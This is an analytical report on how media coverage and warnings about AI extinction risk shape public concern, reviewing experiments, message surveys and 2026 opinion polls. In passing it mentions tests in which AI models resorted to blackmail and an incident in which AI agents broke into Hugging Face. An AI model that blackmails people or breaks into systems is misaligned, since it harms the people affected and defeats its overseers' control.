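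News coverage of extinction risk relies on commentators because there are no victims to interview. Chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in the 2026 articles that Sanchis studied. They are easy to quote because they announce products, give speeches and employ press officers. But they don't always warn of danger, and in Sanchis's count they generated the most positive coverage of any group. *Disappointment or hype?* likewise found a more positive tone when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers.

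Warnings do not guarantee publicity either. According to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, which covers 12,000 articles from 2025, OpenAI received 22 per cent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic only 4 per cent, although Anthropic presented itself as the cautious company throughout that year. Its visibility rose sharply in 2026, after it clashed with the American government over export controls and military uses of AI. The public dispute gave reporters new events to cover, which years of general warnings had not done.

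Novelty also affects which risks get covered. Nguyen notes that nanotechnology received a lot of attention between 2000 and 2008 and very little afterwards, and that in Israel the mobile game Pokémon Go set off a media panic about its players' health and safety. The same pattern could hide a growing harm from AI. Newspapers put the first deepfake of a politician on the front page but may not report the thousandth, even if it does as much damage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports into 14 themes and found that some were losing coverage relative to others. Regulators can't tell from such a decline whether the harm itself has become rarer.

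Databases of AI incidents have the same gaps because they draw on the news. An official who used one to decide which harms were most common would partly be measuring what editors like to publish. The OECD itself has called incidents reported in the media "only the tip of the iceberg".

### Why counting articles does not measure influence

A count treats a front-page investigation and a paragraph on an inside page as equal. Suppose that 7 of every 100 articles about AI harm concern extinction and that each attracts 50,000 readers, while the other 93 attract 1,000 readers each. Extinction's share of all reading is then

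(7 × 50,000) ÷ (7 × 50,000 + 93 × 1,000) ≈ 79 per cent.

Frightening material about AI may well attract a larger audience. Kim and Jung cite a study by Schwarz (2024) of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI, in which videos that emphasized threats to society more were more likely to attract views and comments. The study left out unpopular videos, so it can't show how many alarming videos few people watched. The threats to society may also include unemployment and surveillance, as well as extinction.

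Readers' priorities can also differ from those of the news. The South Korean articles most closely matched the definition of cybersecurity risk, while the comments most closely matched that of misuse and gave jobs more prominence than the articles did. Many commenters discussed short selling, smartphones or copyright in web comics. Kim and Jung concluded that the news media had only limited power to amplify risk, though people who comment on articles aren't typical readers.

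In CARMA's survey, public trust in AI rose from 26 per cent in 2025 to 30 per cent in 2026, although negative coverage more than doubled. Sanchis suggests that everyday experience with AI increasingly shapes what people think of it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024 and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. They found that people rely on ready-made "frames", such as seeing AI as a mere tool or as something with a mind, to cope with the amount of new information. Two people with different frames could read the same article about the blackmail test and form opposite opinions of it.

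A rare message can still have a large effect if an influential person hears it. The one-sentence statement on extinction was a tiny part of the text published about AI in 2023, but von der Leyen read it to the European Parliament within four months. Counts of social media posts also don't distinguish paid posts from those written out of conviction.

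## Experiments on what warnings do to people's worries

To test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about biased hiring, experimenters decide at random who sees a warning. If the people who saw it then report different worries from those who did not, the warning is the likely cause. A count of articles can't show this because readers choose their own news, and people who already fear extinction may read more about it.

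### Testing the distraction claim with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans, for a total of 10,800. Nobody took part in more than one experiment. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting any data.

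In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi divided participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about harms AI already causes, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that any difference in people's answers would come from the content and not the writing.

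Participants then rated possible consequences of AI. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each one or be capable of causing it (the "capability" question). Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this wording could mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately about its likelihood over the next ten years and its impact if it occurred. The third study used all three questions.

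The existential headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI can cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The 0.25-point rise is about 6 per cent of the scale's four-point range, a small effect from a few minutes' reading.

People remained more concerned about everyday harms, such as misinformation and job losses, than about an existential disaster. In the third study, they thought AI was more capable of causing everyday harms and that those harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, probably because the scale didn't go high enough to separate the end of humanity from lesser harms.

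| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause everyday harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of everyday harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
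| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of everyday harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. An adjusted p-value is raised to account for the number of differences tested. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Without the adjustment, testing them all at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about three or four false findings even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

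Six of the seven estimates show increased worry about everyday harms, though only one of the increases is statistically significant after adjustment. If warnings of catastrophe distracted people from everyday harms, most of the estimates should show decreases.

### The result that fits less well

The exception comes from the second study, in which people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of everyday harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 10. That is about 5 per cent of the range, nearly as large as the increase in belief in catastrophe. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, but it is almost as strong evidence as 0.049 would be. The impact question is also the closest measure of how much people think a harm matters, which is what the distraction claim is about.

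Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the third study, and this time the rating rose by 0.11 points. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.146, so a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect is

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to +0.40.

On this evidence, the headlines are unlikely to have lowered the rating by more than about 2 per cent of the scale. The second study included Britons, and its participants rated one statement about each kind of consequence, whereas those in the third rated all the statements. Either difference, or chance, could explain the discrepancy.

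The paper's title states that existential narratives "do not distract", but the claim in its text is only that the experiments found no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes likewise said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites the experiments in support of the stronger claim in its title. The first study supports that claim, because worry about everyday harms rose along with worry about catastrophe, but the third study supports it only weakly.

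The control group in the first study read nothing, so even that study's increase in concern about everyday harms may have occurred just because the existential headlines reminded people of AI. A control group that read dull headlines about AI would have helped to rule this out.

### What one reading cannot settle

Ratings let a participant give both extinction and biased hiring 9 out of 10. The experiments could therefore miss a finite pool of worry that shows only when people have to choose where to give their time or money. The first two studies also asked participants to rank the risks, but Hoes and Gilardi used the ratings to test for distraction.

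People can also keep believing in a harm after they stop paying attention to it. Someone who reads about rogue AI every day might still agree that AI can produce biased decisions, but no longer read about them or complain to a legislator. Two of the three questions measured belief in what AI can or will do, so the answers to them could stay the same even if people lost all interest.

Years of coverage could have a larger effect than five headlines if each story adds a little, or a smaller one if readers grow used to the subject. The experiments also measured opinion in the first half of 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and company heads called for a slowdown. People who think of catastrophe as science fiction may find it easy to set aside when they rate everyday harms, but harder after they have seen a real incident. Experiments on individual readers can't show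 how a research funder or a legislature divides its effort.

Within those limits, the evidence is fairly strong, because the samples were large, the hypotheses were on record beforehand, and the third study repeated the earlier ones. The studies are good evidence against some critics' claim that people who read extinction stories stop believing in present harms.

### A longer and more frightening text

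In a later experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people much more to read. Between January and May 2026, they surveyed 815 Americans with no training in computer science before and after each read a packet of three articles. The "Doomsday" packet, which 97 people read, contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

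Those readers became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. The answers on society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinion had shifted than if it had not, and the answers on testing were about 37 times more probable.

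Readers' views hardly changed on whether AI will match or replace human workers, or on how much blame users and developers deserve when AI causes harm. The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, which is surprising because that was the subject of the packet. The warning seems to have worsened people's general view of AI more than it changed their view of the danger it described. That fits the amplification theory, in which a scare about one kind of AI makes people suspicious of all AI, better than it fits the distraction claim.

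The Doomsday readers, however, had no comparison group. Hou and colleagues included the packet mainly to check that a single reading could change opinions at all, and compared readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. They also asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so part of the change in answers about testing may come from the change in questions. The question about society was the same both times, which makes its result more reliable.

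Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that a verb such as "says" can encourage readers to see an intentional speaker, as in the headlines about what Grok had said. In the main experiment, Hou and colleagues tested whether such human-like descriptions of AI change opinions. They prepared two versions of the same neutral articles, writing in one that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do" and in the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

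The wording made little or no difference. The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Three outcomes concerned who is responsible for harm, so the experiment bears on Ahmadzai's charge that companies describe their models as wilful agents to escape blame. Reading human-like language in one sitting did not lead people to shift blame from the developer to the machine, though companies may well use such language for that purpose. Hou and colleagues leave open whether years of exposure would have that effect.

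### Experts and newcomers

Warnings also affect some audiences more than others. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts to read. Three were warnings: an extract by Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a comparison text, a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI that did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

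The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no significant difference between the texts. He suggests that experts hold settled worldviews, in which AI is either a tool people control or an agent they may not control. The experts found Russell's extract the most convincing, and one objected to "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" in one of the texts.

The study was too small to show that warnings don't work on experts. Only 87 of them reached the final part, or about 22 for each text. Answers to statements like these typically had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the 5-point scale. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two texts in the answers people gave afterwards, the true difference would have to be about

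2.8 × 1.2 × √(2 ÷ 22) ≈ 1.0 point.

That is four times the effect Hoes and Gilardi found on the public. Comparing each expert's answers before and after improves precision, but probably not enough to detect an effect as small as Hoes and Gilardi's. About 90 per cent of the people Field emailed did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

People new to the subject changed their views more at a book event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Before and after the event, they asked the audience for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After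 a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 people, out of about 180, who answered both times and whose answers could be matched.

The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but people chose from seven ranges, so the median moved up by only one range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

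People who attend a talk with that title are unusual, and 93 per cent of the 89 agreed beforehand that extinction risk should be a global priority. There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from people giving the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Some who found the talk unconvincing may have left before the second survey. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. The survey is decent evidence that a sympathetic audience will become more worried after an hour, and that newcomers' views change most, but it had no questions about everyday harms, so it can't show whether the talk distracted anyone from them.

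### Making a danger feel close

Campaigners often try to make a remote danger feel personal. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou et al., 2026) tests one way of doing this. An AI system asks about a participant's life and writes the opening of a story in which some event disrupts that life. The participant then continues the story while the system suggests the next few words.

The two experiments were about cuts to American science funding (1,007 participants) and a cyberattack on satellites (894 participants), not AI risk. In the first, participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. One comparison group read an expert-written story about the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

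Writing about their own lives made both dangers feel closer to participants than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. If answers follow a bell curve, the average writer felt the dangers were closer than about 64 per cent of the readers did.

The effects on policy support were less predictable. Compared with the expert's story, support rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding, and the rise for science funding was not statistically significant when compared with writing about something unrelated. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. In both experiments, the estimated effects were also larger among people who knew less about the subject.

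If the same holds for AI, personal stories would change opinions most on dangers people have given little thought. Those might include a runaway system and a hiring algorithm that works out of sight, but nobody has yet tried the method on either. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to make "real or manufactured risks" feel personal to a chosen audience.

Personal stories can also distract people from the issue they are meant to illustrate. In the science experiment, about 13 per cent of the substantive criticisms came from people who became absorbed in their own predicament and thought less about funding policy. Others rejected the story because they found its 14-month wait unrealistic. A campaign that frightens people with one vivid case may therefore leave them worried about that case but not about the law.

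*How the Perceived Economic Risk of Workplace AI Affects Sharing*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, describes an earlier experiment in which researchers told some people that AI would affect "your income" and others that it would affect "economies everywhere". The general story made the issue feel more relevant to people's own lives. Those who found it relevant saw greater economic risk, and those who saw greater risk were more willing to share the story.

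Kirkpatrick, one of the researchers, noted in *Communicating Proximity* that this contradicts construal-level theory, which holds that concrete, individual cases feel nearer than abstract ones. Readers can easily dismiss a stranger's claim about their own income, but a threat to every economy plainly includes them. Participants in the later experiments supplied the personal details themselves, which may be why the personal approach worked there. The evidence that relevance leads to worry, and worry to sharing, is weaker than the evidence for the first result, because the researchers assigned the stories at random but could not assign how relevant each person found them.

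### Which message wins a forced choice

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who worry about catastrophe themselves, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should lead with everyday harms, because three years of prominent warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, one of the groups that reportedly worked with influencers on messages about superintelligence.

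A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages and asked which would be most likely, and which least likely, to make the person take action, such as signing a petition.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about inequality and mental health scored lower. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

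Since every question produces one winner and one loser, this method can only measure how messages compare with one another. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown.

A message that people saw 100 times and chose 40 times as best and 15 times as worst would score 0.25. Every choice of a best message is matched by a choice of a worst one, so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive. The survey therefore supports the claim that jobs and children motivate Americans more than extinction does, but it doesn't show that extinction fails to motivate them. Each theme also had only three messages, so a few unlucky wordings could affect the results. For example, one message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

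The survey recorded only what people said would move them, and didn't require them to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that they inferred the psychological explanation from research on other topics. Part of that explanation is hard to reconcile with the other experiments, in which people who read or heard about extinction did not simply dismiss it. Perhaps a warning can make people believe in a danger without making them act on it.

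The campaigners ultimately hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to laws that also guard against catastrophe. A scandal over chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, might lead to compulsory safety tests and outside audits for all advanced AI. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that legislators might instead stop at age limits for chatbots, and their survey did not test which outcome is more likely. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements about children and work, which appeared three months later, fit the same strategy, but this does not show that the institute got the idea from the paper.

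The survey is one of the few studies to make people choose between dangers, and they mostly chose the everyday ones. But everyone saw messages from the whole set, so the survey can't show whether seeing mainly extinction stories over time would have changed their choices.

### An experiment with a fixed budget

A better test of crowding out would combine random assignment with a forced choice and last for months. Researchers could send participants three short news items a week for three months. One group would read about AI catastrophe, a second about everyday harms from AI, a third about a frightening subject unrelated to AI, such as pandemics, and a fourth about neutral developments in AI. The third group would show whether any alarming news has the same effect, and the fourth would show whether any news about AI does.

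Participants would then divide a fixed sum, say $100, among several causes. The list must include causes unrelated to AI. If people could choose only between preventing catastrophe and preventing everyday harms, giving more to one would mean giving less to the other, and the results would suggest distraction whether or not it existed. Suppose the group that read neutral news divided its money as in the first row below.

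| | AI catastrophe | Everyday AI harms | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After neutral news | $10 | $30 | $60 |
| After catastrophe news, if it displaces other causes | $20 | $30 | $50 |
| After catastrophe news, if it displaces everyday harms | $20 | $20 | $60 |

The share of AI money that goes to everyday harms falls from 75 per cent to 60 or 50 per cent in the last two rows. But the distraction claim predicts a fall in the amount of money, which happens only in the last row.

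The researchers should pay out some of the donations, because people give more freely when the money is imaginary. They should also specify in advance that their main outcome is the amount donated to address everyday harms, so that one surprising result among dozens does not mislead anyone. They should repeat the exercise a month after the last news item to see whether the effect lasts.

Such an experiment would be affordable. If people's donations to everyday harms had a standard deviation of $20, a common rule of thumb for detecting a difference of $2 between two groups gives

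16 × (20 ÷ 2)² = 1,600 people in each group,

or 6,400 in all. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited, though many people would drop out over three months, so the researchers would have to start with more.

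## What surveys say people fear, and what changed in September 2026

Unlike experiments, which test how a warning affects the people who read it, surveys of representative samples show what a whole population fears. By autumn 2026 most Americans were worried about AI, but the level of worry that polls found depended heavily on the questions they used. There is little evidence that opinion changed abruptly in September, when the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development.

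### American opinion in autumn 2026

The most alarming figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. In it, 73 per cent of American adults said they were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". But when asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

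Most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted companies to slow development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 18 September 2026). In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 8 October 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (also reported in Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

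Concern about AI differed by party. The Economist/YouGov (2026) published tables for 1,401 registered voters interviewed from 18 to 21 September. In that week's polling, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

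### How the question changes the answer

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of randomly selected people. He left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because these can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3 per cent did when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample.

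The table shows three of the surveys Roser compared and one described in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

| Survey in 2026 | Adults | Negative answer | Positive answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned than excited: 52% | More excited than concerned: 9% | 37% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | 1,277 | Negative impact on society: 39% | Positive impact: 11% | 50% |
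| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm than good in daily life: 55% | More good than harm: 34% | 11% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Bad for society: 57% | Good for society: 42% | 1% |

Pew offered a middle answer, which 37 per cent took, while the ABC poll pushed nearly everyone to choose between good and bad. Among people who took a side, 85 per cent were negative in the Pew survey (52 ÷ 61), compared with 58 per cent in the ABC survey (57 ÷ 99). In the full samples, the negative shares were similar, at 52 per cent for Pew and 57 per cent for ABC, but the positive shares were 9 and 42 per cent. A middle answer therefore seems to attract mainly mild optimists. The questions also differed, since someone can expect AI to be good for society and still feel more concerned than excited. To isolate the effect of the middle answer, a pollster would have to ask a random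 half of the sample a question that includes it and the other half the same question without it.

People are also gloomier about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of respondents in the October poll said AI was bad for society, while 49 per cent said it was bad for them personally. The gap was larger in a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) online survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, in which 48.6 per cent considered AI very or extremely risky for society but only 34.7 per cent said so of the average American. Society consists of average Americans, so some people must have been thinking of something other than harm to individuals, such as damage to elections.

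Poll results vary most on questions about extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, which people can agree with even if they think the risk is small. In the ABC poll two weeks later, 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of extinction.

Like Hoes and Gilardi's first question, "How concerned are you" mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A contributor to the online discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* made this criticism of YouGov's version. Someone who puts the chance of everyone dying at 1 in 100 could reasonably be very concerned, so the 73 per cent doesn't measure how many Americans expect a catastrophe.

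Answers about feelings can overlap too. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adults choose as many words as they liked to describe their feelings about AI, 54 per cent chose "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned" and 38 per cent "skeptical". These add up to 139 per cent, which means many people chose more than one.

### Concern, priority among AI harms and priority among all problems

People can be concerned about dozens of dangers, so concern about one doesn't make it a priority, though campaigners and journalists often treat it as if it did. Extinction from AI looks less important when pollsters compare it with other worries about AI than when they only ask people whether they are worried, and less important still when they compare it with every other public problem.

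By the first measure, nearly three-quarters of Americans are concerned. By the second, extinction came last of the five dangers that ABC reported:

| Possible result of AI's growth | Share calling it a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
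| Human extinction | 33% |

Fears about technology in general follow a similar order. YouGov found that 84 per cent of Americans were concerned about its effects on misinformation and 83 per cent about its effects on privacy, but only 41 per cent were concerned about a technology ending the human race. If years of warnings about extinction had pushed everyday harms out of people's minds, we would expect extinction to rank much higher. We cannot tell from these lists whether everyday harms would have scored even higher without the warnings.

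The third measure comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. That leaves about 2 per cent who did both. The share of voters naming AI was therefore

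2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, and

(6 − 2) ÷ 73 ≈ 5 per cent of everyone else.

The percentages are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or smaller, but expecting extinction clearly did little to make AI a political priority. These voters may still care about extinction but think that it is far away, that politicians can't prevent it, or that they need to pay the rent first. The survey came before the break-in at Hugging Face and the September warnings.

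By late September, 71 per cent of Americans preferred candidates who supported stricter rules for AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). This result doesn't show how voters rank AI against other issues. A voter who prefers strict AI rules can still choose a candidate because of food prices.

### Before and after September 2026

Measuring whether opinion changed after Amodei's call for a slowdown and his rivals' replies on 12 September requires questions that pollsters asked in the same words before and after that date. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare, and most surveys from 2026 can't be used for this comparison. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, surveyed Americans about AI twice that year, but the second round ended in July.

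Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos did repeat questions. Quinnipiac's earlier figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 March.

| Answer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% on 17–20 September | +3 points |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% in September | −2 points |
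| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 34% in March | 34% in September | 0 |

The Reuters/Ipsos poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. A comparison of two polls is less precise than either alone, because both contain chance errors. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin for the change is

3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points,

so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Reuters called the September figure the highest since the series began in March, which makes some increase over the year more plausible. Quinnipiac described its own results as little changed.

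Neither question is about extinction. Americans may have become much more afraid of losing control of AI without changing their general opinion of it, since that opinion was already poor. The 73 per cent figure is a single measurement, so it can't show whether this fear rose.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. If these warnings caused the whole 3-point increase, and affected only the people who followed the news, opinion in that group moved by about 4 points (3 ÷ 0.69). That would be a modest effect for one of the most heavily reported weeks in the industry's history.

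The warnings of 2023 also had mixed results. YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In early April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov (2023)). By November, after the one-sentence statement on extinction, 43 per cent of 1,989 adults were (YouGov (2023)). But in Britain the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose by 10 points, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number* (2023). In the British survey, unlike the American one, people had to choose between threats, so a famous warning may move a danger up people's lists without making more people say they are worried.

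### What could have caused a change

Even if there were a large and certain rise in September, company warnings would be only one of several possible explanations. The Reuters/Ipsos interviews also followed news of the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei cited the break-in in his essay, so many people will have heard about it and his warning in the same report. A survey can't separate the effects of the two, and respondents may not know which one changed their minds.

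Job fears were growing well before September. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In February 2026, 58 per cent had little or no trust in AI, according to YouGov (2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, a worry he could have had without hearing it from Amodei. But job fears don't explain every rise in concern about AI. YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race grew during 2025, while the share of people who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell.

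The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign began in February and concentrated first on five states. If the advertisements worked, opinion should have changed more in those states than elsewhere. National polls are too small to show whether it did. About 9 per cent of Americans live in the five states, so a sample of 1,277 would include roughly 115 of them, with a margin of error of about 9 points. A survey that could test the effect would need thousands of people in the five states and in similar states that the campaign did not target.

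Signals from party leaders may matter more than any of these over a longer period. Between 2023 and 2026 the share of liberals who worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). Both groups lived through the same incidents and warnings. Trump, meanwhile, made AI a national cause and called warnings about it a "hoax". Liberals may have grown more worried because he and the company heads seemed to be allies, or conservatives might have grown more worried too if he had not reassured them. The gap may also exist because the two groups watch different news.

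YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing concern in Britain, where American party loyalties and advertisements should have had much less influence. But British people read about the same break-in and executives.

Daily interviews throughout the summer would have helped show whether opinion moved in July with the break-in, on 12 September with the essay, or steadily throughout. An investigator would still need to compare people who saw the news with people who missed it, and people who avoid the news differ from those who follow it. Polls alone therefore cannot establish the link between a message and a belief, so a rise or fall in a poll neither proves nor disproves risk manufacturing.

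### Where experts and the public differ

Some writers take experts' relative calm as evidence that the public's fear is manufactured. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract gives 1,110) to each rate 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do within ten years. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public's average rating for risk was 34.7 and the experts' was 19.3. For benefit, the public's average was −5.2 and the experts' was 15.3.

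The averages hide large differences between statements. A positive likelihood score means the group thought the development would probably happen, and a positive value score means the group would welcome it.

| Within ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | −80.8 | −43.4 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 | −50.8 | −45.8 |
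| destroys many jobs | +56.5 | +45.7 | +2.9 | −33.5 |
| supervises our private life | +61.1 | +55.6 | −66.7 | −50.6 |
| drives cars independently | +60.2 | +68.9 | +50.0 | +3.6 |

If the experts are right, the first two rows are the best evidence that the public is mistaken. Both groups thought the destruction of humanity unlikely, but the experts thought it much less likely than the public did. Yet the value ratings suggest that many people did not use the scale literally. The public rated the end of humanity −43.4, almost the same as AI causing personal loneliness (−43.5). People who give moderate answers to everything will seem to think an unlikely event is more likely than they really do, which could explain part of the gap between the two groups.

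The experts' figures are not a reliable standard either. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through their own contacts and by emailing researchers. Of the 119 experts, 77 were from Germany and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI. Each expert rated 15 of the 71 statements, so each statement received about 25 ratings. The experts also answered before the incidents of 2026, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at forecasting what society will do with it.

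The difference in values is clearer on jobs. The experts thought mass job losses somewhat more likely than the public did, but they were roughly neutral about whether such losses would be bad, while the public plainly disliked the idea. This could be a sincere difference in values, or academics with secure work may see job losses as progress because they are less likely to lose their own wages. More technical education for the public wouldn't remove the disagreement in either case.

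The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a wider gap in the United States. Among 1,013 experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of 5,410 adults. The American experts were also more optimistic than the public about jobs, with 39 per cent expecting fewer jobs, compared with 64 per cent of the public. The German result does not necessarily contradict this, because AI can destroy many jobs while creating others. But similar shares of American experts and adults, somewhat over half, feared that the government would regulate AI too little, which suggests that experts who like the technology don't necessarily trust companies to manage it.

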